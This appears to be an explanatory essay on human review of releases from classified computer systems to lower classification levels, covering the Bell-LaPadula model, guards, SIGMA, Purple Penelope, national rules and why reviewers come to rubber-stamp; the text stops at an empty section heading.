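# Human Review of Releases from Classified Systems, and Why It Becomes Rubber-Stamping

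## Why a person must approve releases to a lower classification level

Governments store classified information on separate computer systems according to how secret it is. Some information, such as a warning for an allied unit or the answer to a query from an office with no access to secrets, has to reach people on a less secret system. Often a person with a security clearance must review each item and approve its release. The case for this human review starts from a distinction between people and computer programs that American security researchers built into their designs in the 1970s.

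### Levels, clearances and the rule against writing down

The United States recognises four classification levels, in increasing order of the damage that disclosure could do to national security: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, a review for the US Naval Research Laboratory, described how this system worked for paper documents and how computers affected it. A person receives a clearance after the authorities investigate them and judge them trustworthy with information up to a certain level. The holder must also need the information for a particular job, and some subjects, such as nuclear weapons, may form compartments that require a further clearance. The law punishes people who mishandle the information they receive.

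Each paragraph of a classified document has its own level, and these levels usually differ. The document as a whole normally takes the level of its most sensitive part. The American rules for marking such material are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program*, a manual whose third set of changes took effect in January 2025.

Suppose an analyst has a Secret report of twelve paragraphs. Eleven describe an armed group and how an intelligence service watches it. The fourth paragraph is marked Unclassified and says only that floods have cut a mountain road. An allied convoy plans to take that road tonight, and its headquarters has only an unclassified network. The analyst could copy out the paragraph on paper, clear it with the security officer and hand it over, but doing the same on a computer that enforces the usual security model would break a rule.

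Bell and LaPadula developed the model in the early 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation, with money from the US Air Force. It divides a computer system into subjects, which are mostly programs running on behalf of a user, and objects, such as files and messages. Every subject and object has a security level. A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's. This rule is called the simple security condition, and it amounts to "no read up". A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's. This rule is called the *-property (pronounced "star property"), and it amounts to "no write down".

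In a system with compartments, a level is a pair (a, c), where a is the sensitivity and c is the set of compartments, and (a, c) ≥ (b, d) exactly when a ≥ b and c contains every compartment in d. Some levels therefore cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a program at "Secret, Nuclear" may not write to a file at "Secret, NATO", and the reverse is also forbidden.

The *-property is harder to accept than the rule that people without a clearance should not read secrets, because the analyst already has permission to see both the Secret report and the ally's unclassified messages, and the government trusts her to keep them apart. *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) gave the standard reason for not extending that trust to the software she uses. A person who accepts a clearance accepts responsibility for keeping information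 at its proper level. A computer cannot necessarily be trusted in the same way, because of the amount of information it could expose, the speed at which it could do so, and the difficulty of detecting or catching the program responsible.

Secret data can leak even when everyone with a clearance is loyal. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), a tutorial on systems that hold several levels at once, describes an attacker who hides a macro, a small program, in a Confidential word-processing file and asks a colleague with a Top Secret clearance to open it. The macro runs with all of the colleague's permissions. On an ordinary computer, it can copy her Top Secret files into Confidential files the attacker can read, without her noticing. This kind of software is called a Trojan horse. Under the two rules, the theft fails whichever level she is working at, because a macro running at Top Secret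 cannot write to Confidential files and one running at Confidential cannot read Top Secret files. The rules also stop a program that would leak data through a programming error.

Landwehr contrasted programs with older, passive tools such as the pen and the typewriter. Unlike those tools, a program, probably written by a stranger, can leak a document without its user's cooperation.

### Why the rule needs exceptions

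This protection gets in the way when the analyst tries to help the convoy. The program that displays the Secret report runs at Secret, so everything it writes must be labelled Secret or higher, whatever the content. It therefore cannot place the fourth paragraph in an unclassified message. It cannot relabel the report either, because Bell and LaPadula added a principle, "tranquility", that forbids changing the classification of an object in use. The analyst needs downgrading, which means moving information to a lower classification level after a decision that the lower level may hold it. Strictly, downgrading leaves the content unchanged, while sanitising removes the sensitive parts first. Extracting one harmless paragraph from a Secret report has elements of both.

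Such needs arise in ordinary work. Ames and Oestreicher pointed out that someone who reads a Secret message may well want to send an unclassified reply, and that people copy text from one message into another of lower classification. Landwehr concluded that the main fault of the Bell and LaPadula model was that it forbade many operations that are in fact secure. In a second review that year, *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (1981), Landwehr looked at the secure systems that governments and companies had tried to build over the previous ten to fifteen years and found that virtually all applications required functions that violated the model's rules.

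The designers' solution was the trusted process, a program permitted to violate the *-property under controlled conditions. Bell and LaPadula had allowed for this with their "trusted subject", which can be relied on not to compromise security even when it breaks the rule. The exemption only partly solves the problem, because it lets a program write to a lower level, which the *-property exists to prevent. Landwehr also complained that the model gave little guidance on which processes should be exempt.

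One way to make the exemption tolerable is to let the program move information down only after somebody with a clearance agrees. Ames and Oestreicher did this in SIGMA, the military message system they designed, and their reasoning about one small transfer in it applies more widely. A message's identifying number had to pass from a higher process to a lower one through the user, and they assumed that the user would be an effective filter for both "bandwidth" and "checking for reasonableness". That is, the user would be too slow for software to pass large amounts of stolen data through, and would notice a request that made no sense. A person who stops reading no longer checks for reasonableness but still limits bandwidth to some extent, because even a careless person can press a key only so many times an hour. That limit is only partial because one careless keystroke can release a very large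 file.

### Guards, filters and reviewers

When two classification levels are on separate networks, the trusted process is a separate machine called a guard, which sits between them and lets through only what its release policy allows. Guards and similar systems are now officially called cross-domain solutions. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), such a system blocks all traffic by default and passes only data that conforms to rules fixed in advance, and release approval is among the controls it may apply. The more trusted network is the high side, where the analyst's report is, and the less trusted network is the low side, where the ally is waiting.

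An organisation can also carry data across by hand instead of using a guard. The US Defense Security Service (DSS) told users of classified systems that the only "SAFE" way to remove unclassified information was to print it and have a knowledgeable user review it comprehensively, because file formats may hide information that never appears on screen. Printing would work well for one paragraph about a road, but it is impractical for offices that send hundreds of items a day, so they need permanent connections. The US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) says officials may authorise a flow of information between domains to meet essential mission requirements, but must balance the operational need against the risk to every system affected.

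Systems for passing information between classification levels were designed with human reviewers from the beginning. The ACCAT Guard, which the US Navy and the research agency ARPA began to fund in the late 1970s, was to link two databases or networks at different levels. Its operators would monitor requests from the low side and sanitise the answers before they went down. Landwehr reported at the end of 1981 that a prototype existed but the system was still incomplete. By then the US Army was testing a related system, the FORSCOM Guard, in which a single operator screened the traffic of several terminals. Its software also used detailed information about what users were likely to be doing on the host computer to filter more accurately. For two further guards, one of them for planning space shuttle missions, the designers hoped to rely on such information alone and have no operator. Operators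 were already expensive, and engineers were looking for traffic regular enough to handle without them.

Under a US security requirement on the site STIG Viewer (2014), organisations define automatic filters for every decision a machine can make. Where a fully automatic decision is not possible, human review may replace or supplement the filter, and organisations may add reviews wherever they think necessary. When a review is needed, the system waits for the reviewer, the cleared person who decides whether the item may go to the low side.

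A filter suits material with a fixed form, such as a position report, where it can confirm that the right fields are present and that each value is in the permitted range. In the analyst's case, it can check that the fourth paragraph is marked Unclassified, that the file is plain text and that it contains no word on a forbidden list. But suppose the paragraph reads "at 06:40 this morning the road was under water for two kilometres". None of those words is secret, but a member of the armed group who remembers an aircraft overhead at 06:40 would learn what the aircraft was for. A reviewer who knows the operation can see this. Landwehr illustrated the problem with a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", which are perhaps top secret together although each is harmless alone. In 1981 he doubted that a completely general program for sanitising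 documents was feasible, though he expected automatic methods for highly formatted data within a few years.

Human reviewers also miss things, some of which software handles better. A person reading a page cannot see data encoded in the spacing or in an image, but a filter can remove or rewrite the parts of a file that might carry it. Even so, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that no cross-domain solution for complex types of data is likely to remove this risk entirely, and that lists of forbidden words alone will not stop a deliberate leak.

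### Two errors, and the meaning of rubber-stamping

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A wrongful release is approving an item that contains something that should have stayed on the high side, such as the paragraph with the time of the flight in it. A wrongful hold is refusing an item in which nothing needed protection. If the reviewer refuses a paragraph that mentions only the flood, for example, the allied convoy drives to a road that has washed away. A reviewer can eliminate wrongful releases by refusing everything, or wrongful holds by approving everything, so counting only one kind of error is a poor way to measure the quality of the review.

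The two errors also differ in how soon anyone discovers them. The convoy's commander will complain about a wrongful hold the same night. A wrongful release may produce no complaint, because the people who benefit from it have reason to keep quiet. Cryptosmith notes that a weakness in a defence system may go undetected until a diplomatic or military disaster reveals it. A reviewer may therefore hear complaints about excessive caution for years without learning of a wrongful release.

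Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have changed the decision. Suppose a reviewer opens the fourth paragraph, scrolls to the end and approves it. If she would have done the same had it contained the flight time, she has rubber-stamped it, even though the approval was correct. Review time is an imperfect sign of rubber-stamping, because an expert may need only ten seconds for a short paragraph in a familiar format, and a tired reviewer can look at a page for two minutes without taking it in. The habit dates from the mechanism's first use. According to Landwehr, most users of SIGMA confirmed every operation without understanding or thinking about the implications.

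A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because most of what arrives is probably harmless. The analyst chose the fourth paragraph because she believed it was unclassified, and the filter has already rejected the obvious mistakes. A perfectly careful reviewer would therefore approve almost as many of the remaining requests as a reviewer who approved them all without reading them.

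The security rules themselves increase the share of harmless material sent for review. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that several Pentagon offices used in the late 1960s, gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened since logging in. If an analyst read a Secret report in the morning and typed a lunch invitation at noon, the system classified the invitation as Secret. The *-property has much the same effect, since it prevents a program running at Secret from writing anything at a lower level. Landwehr judged, without measurements, that such routine overclassification would lead to routine downgrading, which would make errors and deliberate violations harder to detect.

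The detection rate, the share of unreleasable items that a reviewer refuses, would distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. An ordinary log of approvals and refusals is not enough to calculate it, because the log does not show which approved items should have been refused.

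## What the reviewer must do, step by step

No single rule covers every step in moving an item out of a classified system, and offices set up their guards differently, but guard designs and national security manuals describe much the same sequence. A user submits an item, software filters it, and the item waits in a queue. A reviewer logs in, inspects it and decides whether to release it, and sometimes a second reviewer does the same. The system then records the decision and sends the item down if it was approved. At each step the system checks some things and relies on a person, or on other software, for the rest. Suppose the analyst from the earlier example has copied the paragraph about the flooded road into a plain text file and wants to send it to the allied convoy.

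### From submission to the queue

The reviewer first hands the file to the guard. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (Heckman, Schell and Reed) describes a prototype in which a user does this by copying the file into a directory on the guard. One program receives the file and another moves it into an internal buffer, where it waits for the program that has permission to write to the low side. The guard's operating system lets each program take data only from the one before it, so other software on the machine cannot insert a file partway through the sequence.

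This protects the file while it is on the guard, but it does not establish that the analyst picked the right file or that her computer added nothing to it. This protection also depends on the guard's operating system being sound. Heckman and his co-authors looked at the 19 data-transfer products on the US government's list of available cross-domain systems in January 2012, and judged that most ran on ordinary commercial software that a skilled attacker could subvert. An attacker who controlled a guard could send files down without asking the reviewer. All three authors worked for a company with a more secure design to offer, and they called their look at the list cursory, but any guard depends on its operating system in this way.

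The filters come next. *Data Transfers* (2025), part of the manual that New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) publishes for government agencies, lists the checks that free text must pass before it leaves a classified system. They cover the protective marking, the format, the type and size of the data, forbidden keywords, and unexpected attachments or embedded objects. The flood paragraph passes them all because it is a few lines of plain text with an Unclassified marking and no forbidden word. The marking check relies on whoever marked the paragraph, so if whoever wrote the Secret report had marked it wrongly, the filter would still find a valid label and let it through.

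After filtering, an office may send every item to a person, or only the items that a filter has flagged. The Information Support Server Environment (ISSE), a guard from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, immediately moves a flagged file from the transfer queue to a reviewer's inbox, according to CSIAC, a US defence information centre.

If an office has people look only at flagged files, the reviewer never sees the files its filters don't flag. Suppose the analyst's file includes the sentence that gives away the flight at 06:40, and no keyword search would catch that sentence. The file would go straight to the low side, and the reviewer who could have recognised the danger would never see it.

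### Login, inspection and decision

When a person reviews the item, the system first checks that their account belongs to someone on the list of approvers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also requires approvers to know the information they vouch for, including how sensitive it is and whether it is fit for release, but the system cannot confirm that they do.

This makes it hard to choose a reviewer. GCSB suggests security staff, such as an agency's chief information security officer. A security officer may know the classification rules thoroughly but not know that an aircraft was over the road at 06:40. The analyst probably knows about the aircraft, but she wants the convoy to get its warning tonight, so she is a less impartial judge of her own request.

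The reviewer then opens the item. Under the US defence requirement on human review, which the site ATO Pathways reproduces, the system must display the item in its native form, as the program that created it would show it. A spreadsheet, for example, must appear as a spreadsheet. This display may still not show everything in the file. Reading the item is the step at which somebody considers what an outsider could learn from the text. The system can check this step least, because the guard can record that it displayed the text but not that anyone read it.

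The file waits until the reviewer responds. Under the defence requirement she may, for example, reject it, approve it by forwarding it, or reply by sending it back with a comment. Returning it for editing is often the best choice. If only the time of day is sensitive, the analyst can delete "at 06:40 this morning" and resubmit the file, and the convoy still learns that the road is closed.

An optional ISSE component shows senders the filters' objections so that they can do some of this editing before the file reaches a reviewer. This saves time, but someone who wanted to leak information could use the same feedback to learn which words the filters miss.

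A scan can still stop a file after the reviewer has approved it, because the defence requirement forbids the system from letting a reviewer bypass any additional filters. Some offices also require a second reviewer. The guard can ensure that two different accounts approve the file, but it cannot verify that the second reviewer examines it afresh rather than relying on the first.

The system then logs the transfer. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), a log should ideally show who authorised the transfer, what data moved, where it came from and went to, and when, why and how it moved. The system can fill in most of this automatically, but a person has to enter the reason for the transfer, and the log records whatever that person types.

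For Secret and Top Secret systems, the approver must also sign the data digitally. A digital signature is a code computed from the file and a secret key that only the signer should have. If anyone changes even one character afterwards, the signature no longer matches, so nobody can get a harmless file approved and then swap in another before it leaves.

The signature is particularly important when approval happens outside the guard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the approval function may be in the system the data comes from. In that case, the guard receives only the result of the review. It can check that the signature is valid and that the signer has the authority to release the file, then send the file to the lower-classification system.

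### How SIGMA asked its users to confirm

Ames and Oestreicher published one of the earliest detailed designs for such approvals in 1978, in their account of the SIGMA message system. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built SIGMA for a US Navy and ARPA experiment on how a military command would use computers to handle its messages.

SIGMA divided the screen into windows, each with its own classification level, so a user could work with messages at several levels on one screen. Four lights on the keyboard, one for each level, showed the level of the window the cursor was in, and four more beside the screen showed the highest level on display. Ames and Oestreicher wanted to show users accurately what was happening and make it convenient to do the right thing.

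Behind the screen, a separate program handled each level. Each could read data at its own level or below but write only at its own level. Another program, the trusted process, could break this rule by writing to lower levels, and did so for a few specific jobs.

One job was changing the classification of a text, which any user who already had access to the text could request. The trusted process cleared the screen and showed the text in a plain layout, 19 lines at a time, for the user to confirm. When the user had confirmed all of it, the process logged the change and passed the text to the program at the new level, which filed it there.

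A 200-line report would have taken eleven screens. Once cleared, the display showed only the text in question, and because the text appeared in parts, every line had been on the screen before the change took effect. Ames and Oestreicher described no minimum time for each screen, no question about the contents and no second person. The user who asked for the change also confirmed it.

Many users could lower the classification of a text, but only a select group could send a formal message. In the armed forces, such a message carries the signature of the commander or someone the commander has chosen, so the trusted process checked that the user had authority to release messages and was working at an authorised terminal.

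Release also involved a small downgrade that a user could easily overlook. The messages travelled over AUTODIN, a military network, and some of its terminals, including the one SIGMA used, treated every message header as unclassified. Users wrote the header in the same window as the text, so sending a Secret message lowered the header from Secret to Unclassified. The trusted process therefore made the user confirm that everything in the header was unclassified, and it logged the confirmation before releasing the message.

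The trusted process also passed down lists of message ID numbers. It checked the numbers' format and range, then asked the user to confirm how many there were at each level. A user who had selected three messages but was asked to confirm 300 would realise that something was wrong. If the list contained only one number, SIGMA required no confirmation beyond the function key the user had pressed to give the command.

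Ames and Oestreicher assumed the user would be an effective filter for these identifying numbers. That is fairly plausible, because the user already knows roughly what the right answer is and would notice a wrong one. But to confirm a screen of prose, the user has to look for a sensitive detail that is probably absent, without knowing what it would look like. A user who checks numbers reliably therefore can't be assumed to check eleven screens of text reliably, and Ames and Oestreicher reported no test of either task.

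Ames and Oestreicher also planned for SIGMA to run on a security kernel, the small protected core of an operating system that enforces the security rules on every other program. Their computer, a DEC PDP-10, did not have one. They built the system anyway, and designed it so that users would notice no difference if it were later rebuilt on a kernel. Users saw the confirmation screens, but there was no kernel to stop another program from moving data without confirmation.

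### The American rules and the ISSE guard

The general American rule on human review is a single sentence in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Release 5.1 of the catalogue lists "Human Reviews" as AC-4(9), the ninth enhancement to AC-4, the control on information flow. The text, reproduced in *AC-4(9) Human Reviews* on the reference site myctrl.tools, requires organisations to enforce the use of human reviews for certain information flows under certain conditions. It leaves the flows and conditions blank for each organisation to fill in.

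The strength of the rule depends almost entirely on how each agency fills in those blanks. One agency could comply by requiring a person to review every file leaving its Secret network, and another by requiring review of only the files that a keyword filter has flagged. AC-4(9) also does not specify who the reviewer should be, what she should look for or how long she should take.

The US defence requirement builds on AC-4(9) and leaves the same blanks unfilled. Its stated reason for human review is that filters make mistakes in marginal cases, either releasing sensitive data or blocking data that people need. It adds that the guard must show the item in native form, wait for the reviewer's answer, act on that answer and keep the other filters in force. An engineer can test each of these duties with a sample file. The requirement adds only one condition for the reviewer, which is that she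 must be authorised.

ISSE shows how much room this leaves. The first version, in 1988, was called the USAFE Guard after the US Air Forces in Europe, and it only distributed messages updating units on threats. By the time of CSIAC's account (2015 or later), the guard could transfer more than 140 types of file, including office documents, images, video and chat. The host organisation chooses the filters and can also set the guard's web server for "Reliable Human Review", the American term for inspection and approval by an authorised person on a trustworthy display, with either one or two reviewers.

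Some data does not go through that web server. According to CSIAC, certain applications, including database replication and live video, can connect directly to the core of the guard. In a 2014 military exercise, ISSE carried video to participants in Norway and Germany with a delay of less than half a second, which left no time for anyone to inspect the pictures before they crossed. Requiring two reviewers on the web server therefore would not ensure that even one person had looked at everything the guard let through.

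### The Australian and New Zealand rules

Australia requires more than the American control, because its rule covers all data that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's current guidelines, from September 2026, a "trustworthy source" must review and authorise the data beforehand and then sign it. The guidelines give the chief information security officer or their delegate as an example of such a source.

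The trustworthy source can, however, be a system. The guidelines allow "people and systems" that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised, so an agency could apparently meet the Australian rule with an approved program and no human reviewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2025) already allowed "people and services", and the directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) lists the latest rewording among edits that leave the intent unchanged.

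In New Zealand, GCSB's *Data Import and Export*, from the November 2025 edition of the manual, defines "trusted sources" as people designated to assess and approve releases under delegated authority. Agencies must strictly limit the list of trusted sources and base it on business needs and a risk assessment. The authority that accredits the system must approve the people on the list, and they must hold a security clearance where one is necessary.

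Under the manual, a trusted source "must" approve every transfer from a classified system to one of lower classification. When software cannot determine the classification of a text, a human trusted source "should" assess it, but this is only a recommendation.

In New Zealand, GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* also forbids any gateway that lets data flow directly from a Secret network to an Unclassified one, so the flood paragraph would have to pass through another network to reach the convoy.

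The manual requires agencies to search all text for keywords that suggest information only New Zealanders may see, and to hold back whatever they find until a trusted source other than its originator has reviewed and approved it. The general rule on approval does not mention the originator, so, read literally, it would let an analyst on the list of trusted sources approve her own paragraph.

### What an inspector can verify

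NIST expects organisations to gather evidence on whether their controls are in place, work as intended and satisfy their policies. Much of a release procedure is easy to test this way. An inspector can submit a test file and see whether the guard holds it, try to approve it from an unauthorised account, or change one letter after the approver has signed and see whether the guard refuses the file. The inspector can also compare the names in the log with the list of approvers. If the procedure passes these checks, there is good evidence that an authorised person, or at least someone using that person's account, approved each item and that the approved version was the one released.

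Australian agencies must also verify the transfer logs of Secret and Top Secret systems in full at least once a month. New Zealand recommends a full monthly audit of the logs for free text that leaves through a gateway. An agency that does not carry one out must check random parts of the log every week, at unpredictable times. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that such checks can reveal people abusing their right to transfer data, or unusual patterns that suggest somebody is smuggling it out.

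Suppose a reviewer approves forty files in one working day without reading any of them. Her name is on the list, her signatures are valid, and the files go to the right place at a normal hour. A colleague who read all forty carefully and found nothing wrong would leave the same entries.

NIST warns that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that their underlying requirements are complete, well defined and can be accurately assessed. The requirement for human review falls short of this because neither AC-4(9) nor the defence, Australian and New Zealand rules define how thorough an examination must be to count as a review.

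The signature at least establishes who is responsible. Both the Australian and the New Zealand manuals hold people accountable for the data they transfer. If the armed group obtained the sentence about 06:40, investigators could name the person who approved it and prove which version she signed. They would still not know whether she read the sentence and missed the danger or never read it. A better briefing about the operation might prevent the first mistake but not the second.

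## Making sure the reviewer sees exactly what is released

A reviewer who reads every word on her screen can still approve a wrongful release. The program may display something other than the real file, somebody may change the file after she approves it, or part of it may never appear on the screen. On the technical side, reliable human review therefore requires a guard to provide a trusted path to the reviewer, a binding between her approval and the file, and a complete display.

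### A display that other programs cannot imitate

An office computer runs a word processor, a mail program and much other software that nobody has searched for hostile code. Any program can draw windows, so a Trojan horse could show the reviewer only the harmless paragraph about the flood when the file in the queue also contains the time of the flight. It could also draw a convincing copy of the approval window and collect her password.

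A trusted path is a display and input channel that connects the user directly to the part of the system that enforces security. According to *Method for executing trusted-path commands* (2005), a US patent application, only the user or that protected part can activate the channel, and untrusted code cannot imitate it. On Windows NT, for example, the operating system itself responds to Ctrl-Alt-Del, so a user who presses those keys before typing a password gets the real login screen even if a fake one was on display. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers, required a trusted path for every system in class B2 or above.

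A genuine window must also show the right contents. H-BRS's *Trusted Path* (2016) reproduces Yee's 2002 design principle that the channel must be both "unspoofable and faithful". The patent application gives the example of security logs. If untrusted software displays them, malicious code can alter what appears and hide suspicious activity. A file awaiting release is vulnerable in the same way. If the approval button is on a trusted path but an ordinary word processor shows the text, the reviewer cannot be sure that she read the file's actual contents, even though the system can verify that she clicked.

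### How Purple Penelope asked users to confirm a release

In the 1990s the UK Ministry of Defence wanted to use ordinary commercial software on its classified networks. Its researchers built Purple Penelope, a prototype that added security labels and a trusted path to Windows NT. *A New Strategy For Cots In Classified Systems* (Wiseman and Whittaker, 1997) explains the design. Wiseman had also co-written *The trusted path between SMITE and the user* (1988), about an earlier secure computer.

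Each user of Purple Penelope had a private file store and could read a shared one. Copying a file into the shared store brought up a confirmation box on the trusted path, where no application could fake the user's answer. For releases to another network, the researchers built a prototype firewall with a folder that looked like any other shared store. A user dragged a file into it and confirmed the export, and people outside could then see the file as a web page.

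The main purpose of the confirmation was to expose Trojan horses. If one tried to email a stolen document, the user would be surprised by a request to confirm a message they had never written. Wiseman and Whittaker added that the request must make sense in terms of the user's work. Users could not tell, for example, whether a request to approve one network packet was reasonable. Users of AI agents (AI systems that act through tools) face a similar difficulty when a permission prompt shows a command they cannot interpret.

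Users also had to confirm the file's label when exporting it. Purple Penelope let people lower labels at their own discretion, so a Trojan horse might relabel a Secret file as Unclassified just before its owner sent it. Pomeroy and Wiseman (1998), in *Private desktops and shared store*, described labelling as protection against accidental compromise, with other measures to protect against other kinds of compromise.

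Like SIGMA's check on message numbers, these confirmations mostly test whether the user meant to send something, not whether the contents are safe to release. Wiseman and Whittaker thought that controlling the flow from high to low by content was ineffective, because even people find it very difficult to assess the information in a file. A separate reviewer did not write the files in her queue, so one from a Trojan horse looks to her much like one from the analyst. An office with separate reviewers would therefore benefit from also asking the sender to confirm the request.

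Even a sender who confirms a release may not know everything it contains. *Security Policies*, a survey on the University of Cambridge's computer science site, said Purple Penelope ensured that no Trojan horse could release anything completely unnoticed. But it warned that a clever program could attach classified material to something the user did want to release. The analyst would expect a request to send the flood warning, so she would confirm it even if a program had added a second page to the file since she last looked.

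### Tying the approval to the exact file

The simplest way to stop a file from changing after approval is to have the program that displays it also keep it and send it on. SIGMA's trusted process did this with the text it had shown for confirmation. In a modern guard, the file may pass through several programs or machines between approval and release, so the reviewer's digital signature has to identify the version she approved.

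It usually does this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

Suppose the analyst submits her text file F, which contains only the paragraph about the flooded road. The guard copies F into storage that the analyst's computer cannot change and calculates its hash, h = H(F). The trusted display shows the reviewer this stored copy. When the reviewer approves it, she signs a short record containing h, the label "Unclassified" and the address of the allied headquarters. Immediately before release, another program calculates the hash of the file it is about to send, F′. It sends F′ only if H(F′) = h, the signature is valid, and the label and address match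 the record.

If a Trojan horse adds "at 06:40 this morning" after the approval, the altered file's hash H(F′) no longer equals the approved hash h, and the guard stops the file. The record also includes the destination address because otherwise somebody could reuse the approval to send the same paragraph to a different network.

The hash function also has to be strong enough. To replace F with a secret file, an attacker must find one with the same hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256 if the function has no weakness. An attacker who prepares both files in advance needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because any matching pair will do, but that is still far beyond any computer. Researchers have found much faster ways to make such pairs for MD5, an older hash function, so a guard that relied on it could accept a secret file in place of the approved one.

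The binding is only as reliable as the software that shows the file and supplies the hash. The reviewer cannot calculate a 256-bit hash by hand, and a smart card that signs for her has no screen to show the file. If an untrusted program chooses which hash goes to the card, she may read the flood paragraph but sign the hash of something else. A trusted program must therefore display and hash the same stored copy.

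Some files can also look different without any change to their bytes. A document may load a picture from a server each time somebody opens it, or contain a field that shows the current date. The reviewer and the recipient could then see different contents in files with identical hashes. The guard needs to replace such items with fixed content before the review.

The order of the filters matters for a similar reason. Software that alters files, such as a filter that removes hidden data, should run before the reviewer sees them. If it changes a file after she approves it, the hash no longer matches what she signed. A scan that can only block a file can run after approval without causing this problem.

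Binding also makes the records more useful to investigators. Wiseman and Whittaker described a log in which a user opens "Plans.doc", a Secret file, at 10:30. At 16:50 the user saves a new file, "Expenses.doc", which the system labels Secret because the same word processor has read the plans. The user then downgrades it to Unclassified, prints it and deletes it within four minutes. The log would be the same whether the user was an honest employee claiming expenses or a traitor who had pasted the secret plans into the new file.

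A hash in the log would let an investigator check whether a recovered copy was the version the user released, but nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. Wiseman and Whittaker therefore suggested archiving everything that users printed or emailed. Purple Penelope also kept a copy of every shared file that a user deleted.

### Showing or removing everything in the file

The trusted display and the hash can both work correctly while the reviewer approves something she has never seen. Suppose the analyst makes her warning by opening the Secret report in a word processor and deleting all but the flood paragraph. If the program is tracking changes and hiding them, the screen shows only that paragraph, but the file still contains all twelve. The signature would then prove that the reviewer had approved the entire Secret report.

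For the display to be complete, the guard therefore has to show or remove everything in the file, including hidden spreadsheet columns, speaker's notes in a presentation and the author's name in a document's properties. The US defence guidance on gateways in cross-domain solutions, as copied on STIG Viewer, warns that decisions based on unexamined data may lead to unauthorised releases. The 2014 edition there requires the same filtering for metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file, as for the file's main contents.

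STIG Viewer's *Application Layer Gateway Security Requirements Guide* (2025) still requires reviewers to see data in its native form, and there are good reasons for this rule. A reviewer who sees a spreadsheet as rows and columns can tell which number belongs to which place, and she sees roughly what the recipient will see. If the analyst has crossed out "the road is open", a plain-text copy without the crossing-out would give the reviewer the opposite message.

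Ordinary office programs hide information such as old edits and document properties by design, because most readers do not want to see it. They are also very large, which makes them hard to check for flaws that a hostile file could exploit. Displaying a file in its original application may therefore make the review less complete and weaken the trusted path.

The alternative is to convert the file to something simpler first. Another rule in the guidance, which ATO Pathways reproduces, requires filters based on "fully enumerated formats that restrict data structure and content". The organisation lists everything a file may contain, and the guard rejects anything else. The examples on STIG Viewer include limiting the length of each field, allowing only letters and digits, and prohibiting special characters. Strict rules like these can exclude the invisible characters and trailing spaces that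 even plain text can contain.

Conversion helps only if the guard releases the simpler version. If the reviewer sees plain text but the ally gets the original word-processor file, the ally also gets the eleven deleted paragraphs. The guard can meet both requirements by converting the file first and treating the result as the item for release, because the native form of a plain text file is plain text. This is clearly the better choice for the flood warning, which needs no formatting. A map of the detour would lose its meaning as text, so the office would have to accept a richer format and its greater risk.

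Kurak and McHugh (1992), in *A cautionary note on image downgrading*, warned that visual inspection cannot establish that an image contains nothing hidden. However the image is displayed, a reviewer's approval can therefore cover only what the picture shows.

A display of one complete file can also leave out information the reviewer needs from earlier releases. *Security Policies* gives the example of satellite photographs. A government might safely release any one of them, but the whole collection would reveal what its satellites can see and which places have interested its intelligence services.

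### How people behave when the display is correct

There is little public evidence on how carefully people use such displays. *In Search of Perfect Users* (Issa, Murray and Ernst, 2018) reports a small Australian experiment on a related task. It studied the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a device that puts windows from separate security levels on one screen. A coloured border marks each window's level, and a banner that no application can cover shows which level will receive the user's typing. Researchers had proved mathematically that the device's design and software kept the levels apart, but the proof assumed that users would never type secret information into a window at the wrong level.

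Issa and colleagues tested that assumption on 21 students at the University of Melbourne. Each watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video and then did eleven tasks in about ten minutes. Red windows were private and light blue ones public. The students had a dummy Facebook account and written instructions never to put its password or other private information into a public window.

In the first of two tests within the tasks, a public game of noughts and crosses prompted the students to log in with the Facebook account, although skipping the login was safe and easier. In the second, they had to copy a private four-digit code into a document. The public document was already open and the private one was not, so the safe choice took more effort.

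Nineteen of the 21 students made the right choice both times. One failed both tests, but a researcher had wrongly confirmed to this student that the public login window was the correct one. The other failed only the second test. In a questionnaire afterwards, that student strongly agreed that they had always been aware of which kind of application they were using, and believed they had chosen the correct document. Issa and colleagues suspected that the student had understood the rules but paid too little attention to the coloured indicators.

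The result is encouraging for the design of the display, since most people followed the colours even when it was less convenient. It is much weaker evidence of the error rate to expect in practice. With two failures among 21 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 30 per cent. Issa and colleagues thought the observed rate would probably be too high for security-critical work. The students were protecting a dummy account and had no security clearances. Nobody was trying to deceive them, and ten minutes is too short for a habit to form.

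The students also had an easier task than a reviewer, because they knew the code was private and only had to match it to a red window. The system cannot use a coloured border to mark the words "at 06:40 this morning" as dangerous, because a system that could recognise the danger would not need a reviewer. A perfect display would show her those words and ensure that the guard released only what she saw, but it could not make her read carefully enough to catch the mistake.

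## Why careful checking declines

Researchers have published very little about how carefully guard reviewers read, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other people who look for rare problems in long runs of harmless material. They include radiologists looking for cancers, airport screeners looking for weapons, and doctors responding to automatic warnings about the drugs they prescribe. Their work resembles release review closely in some respects and only loosely in others.

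### Too many files for the time available

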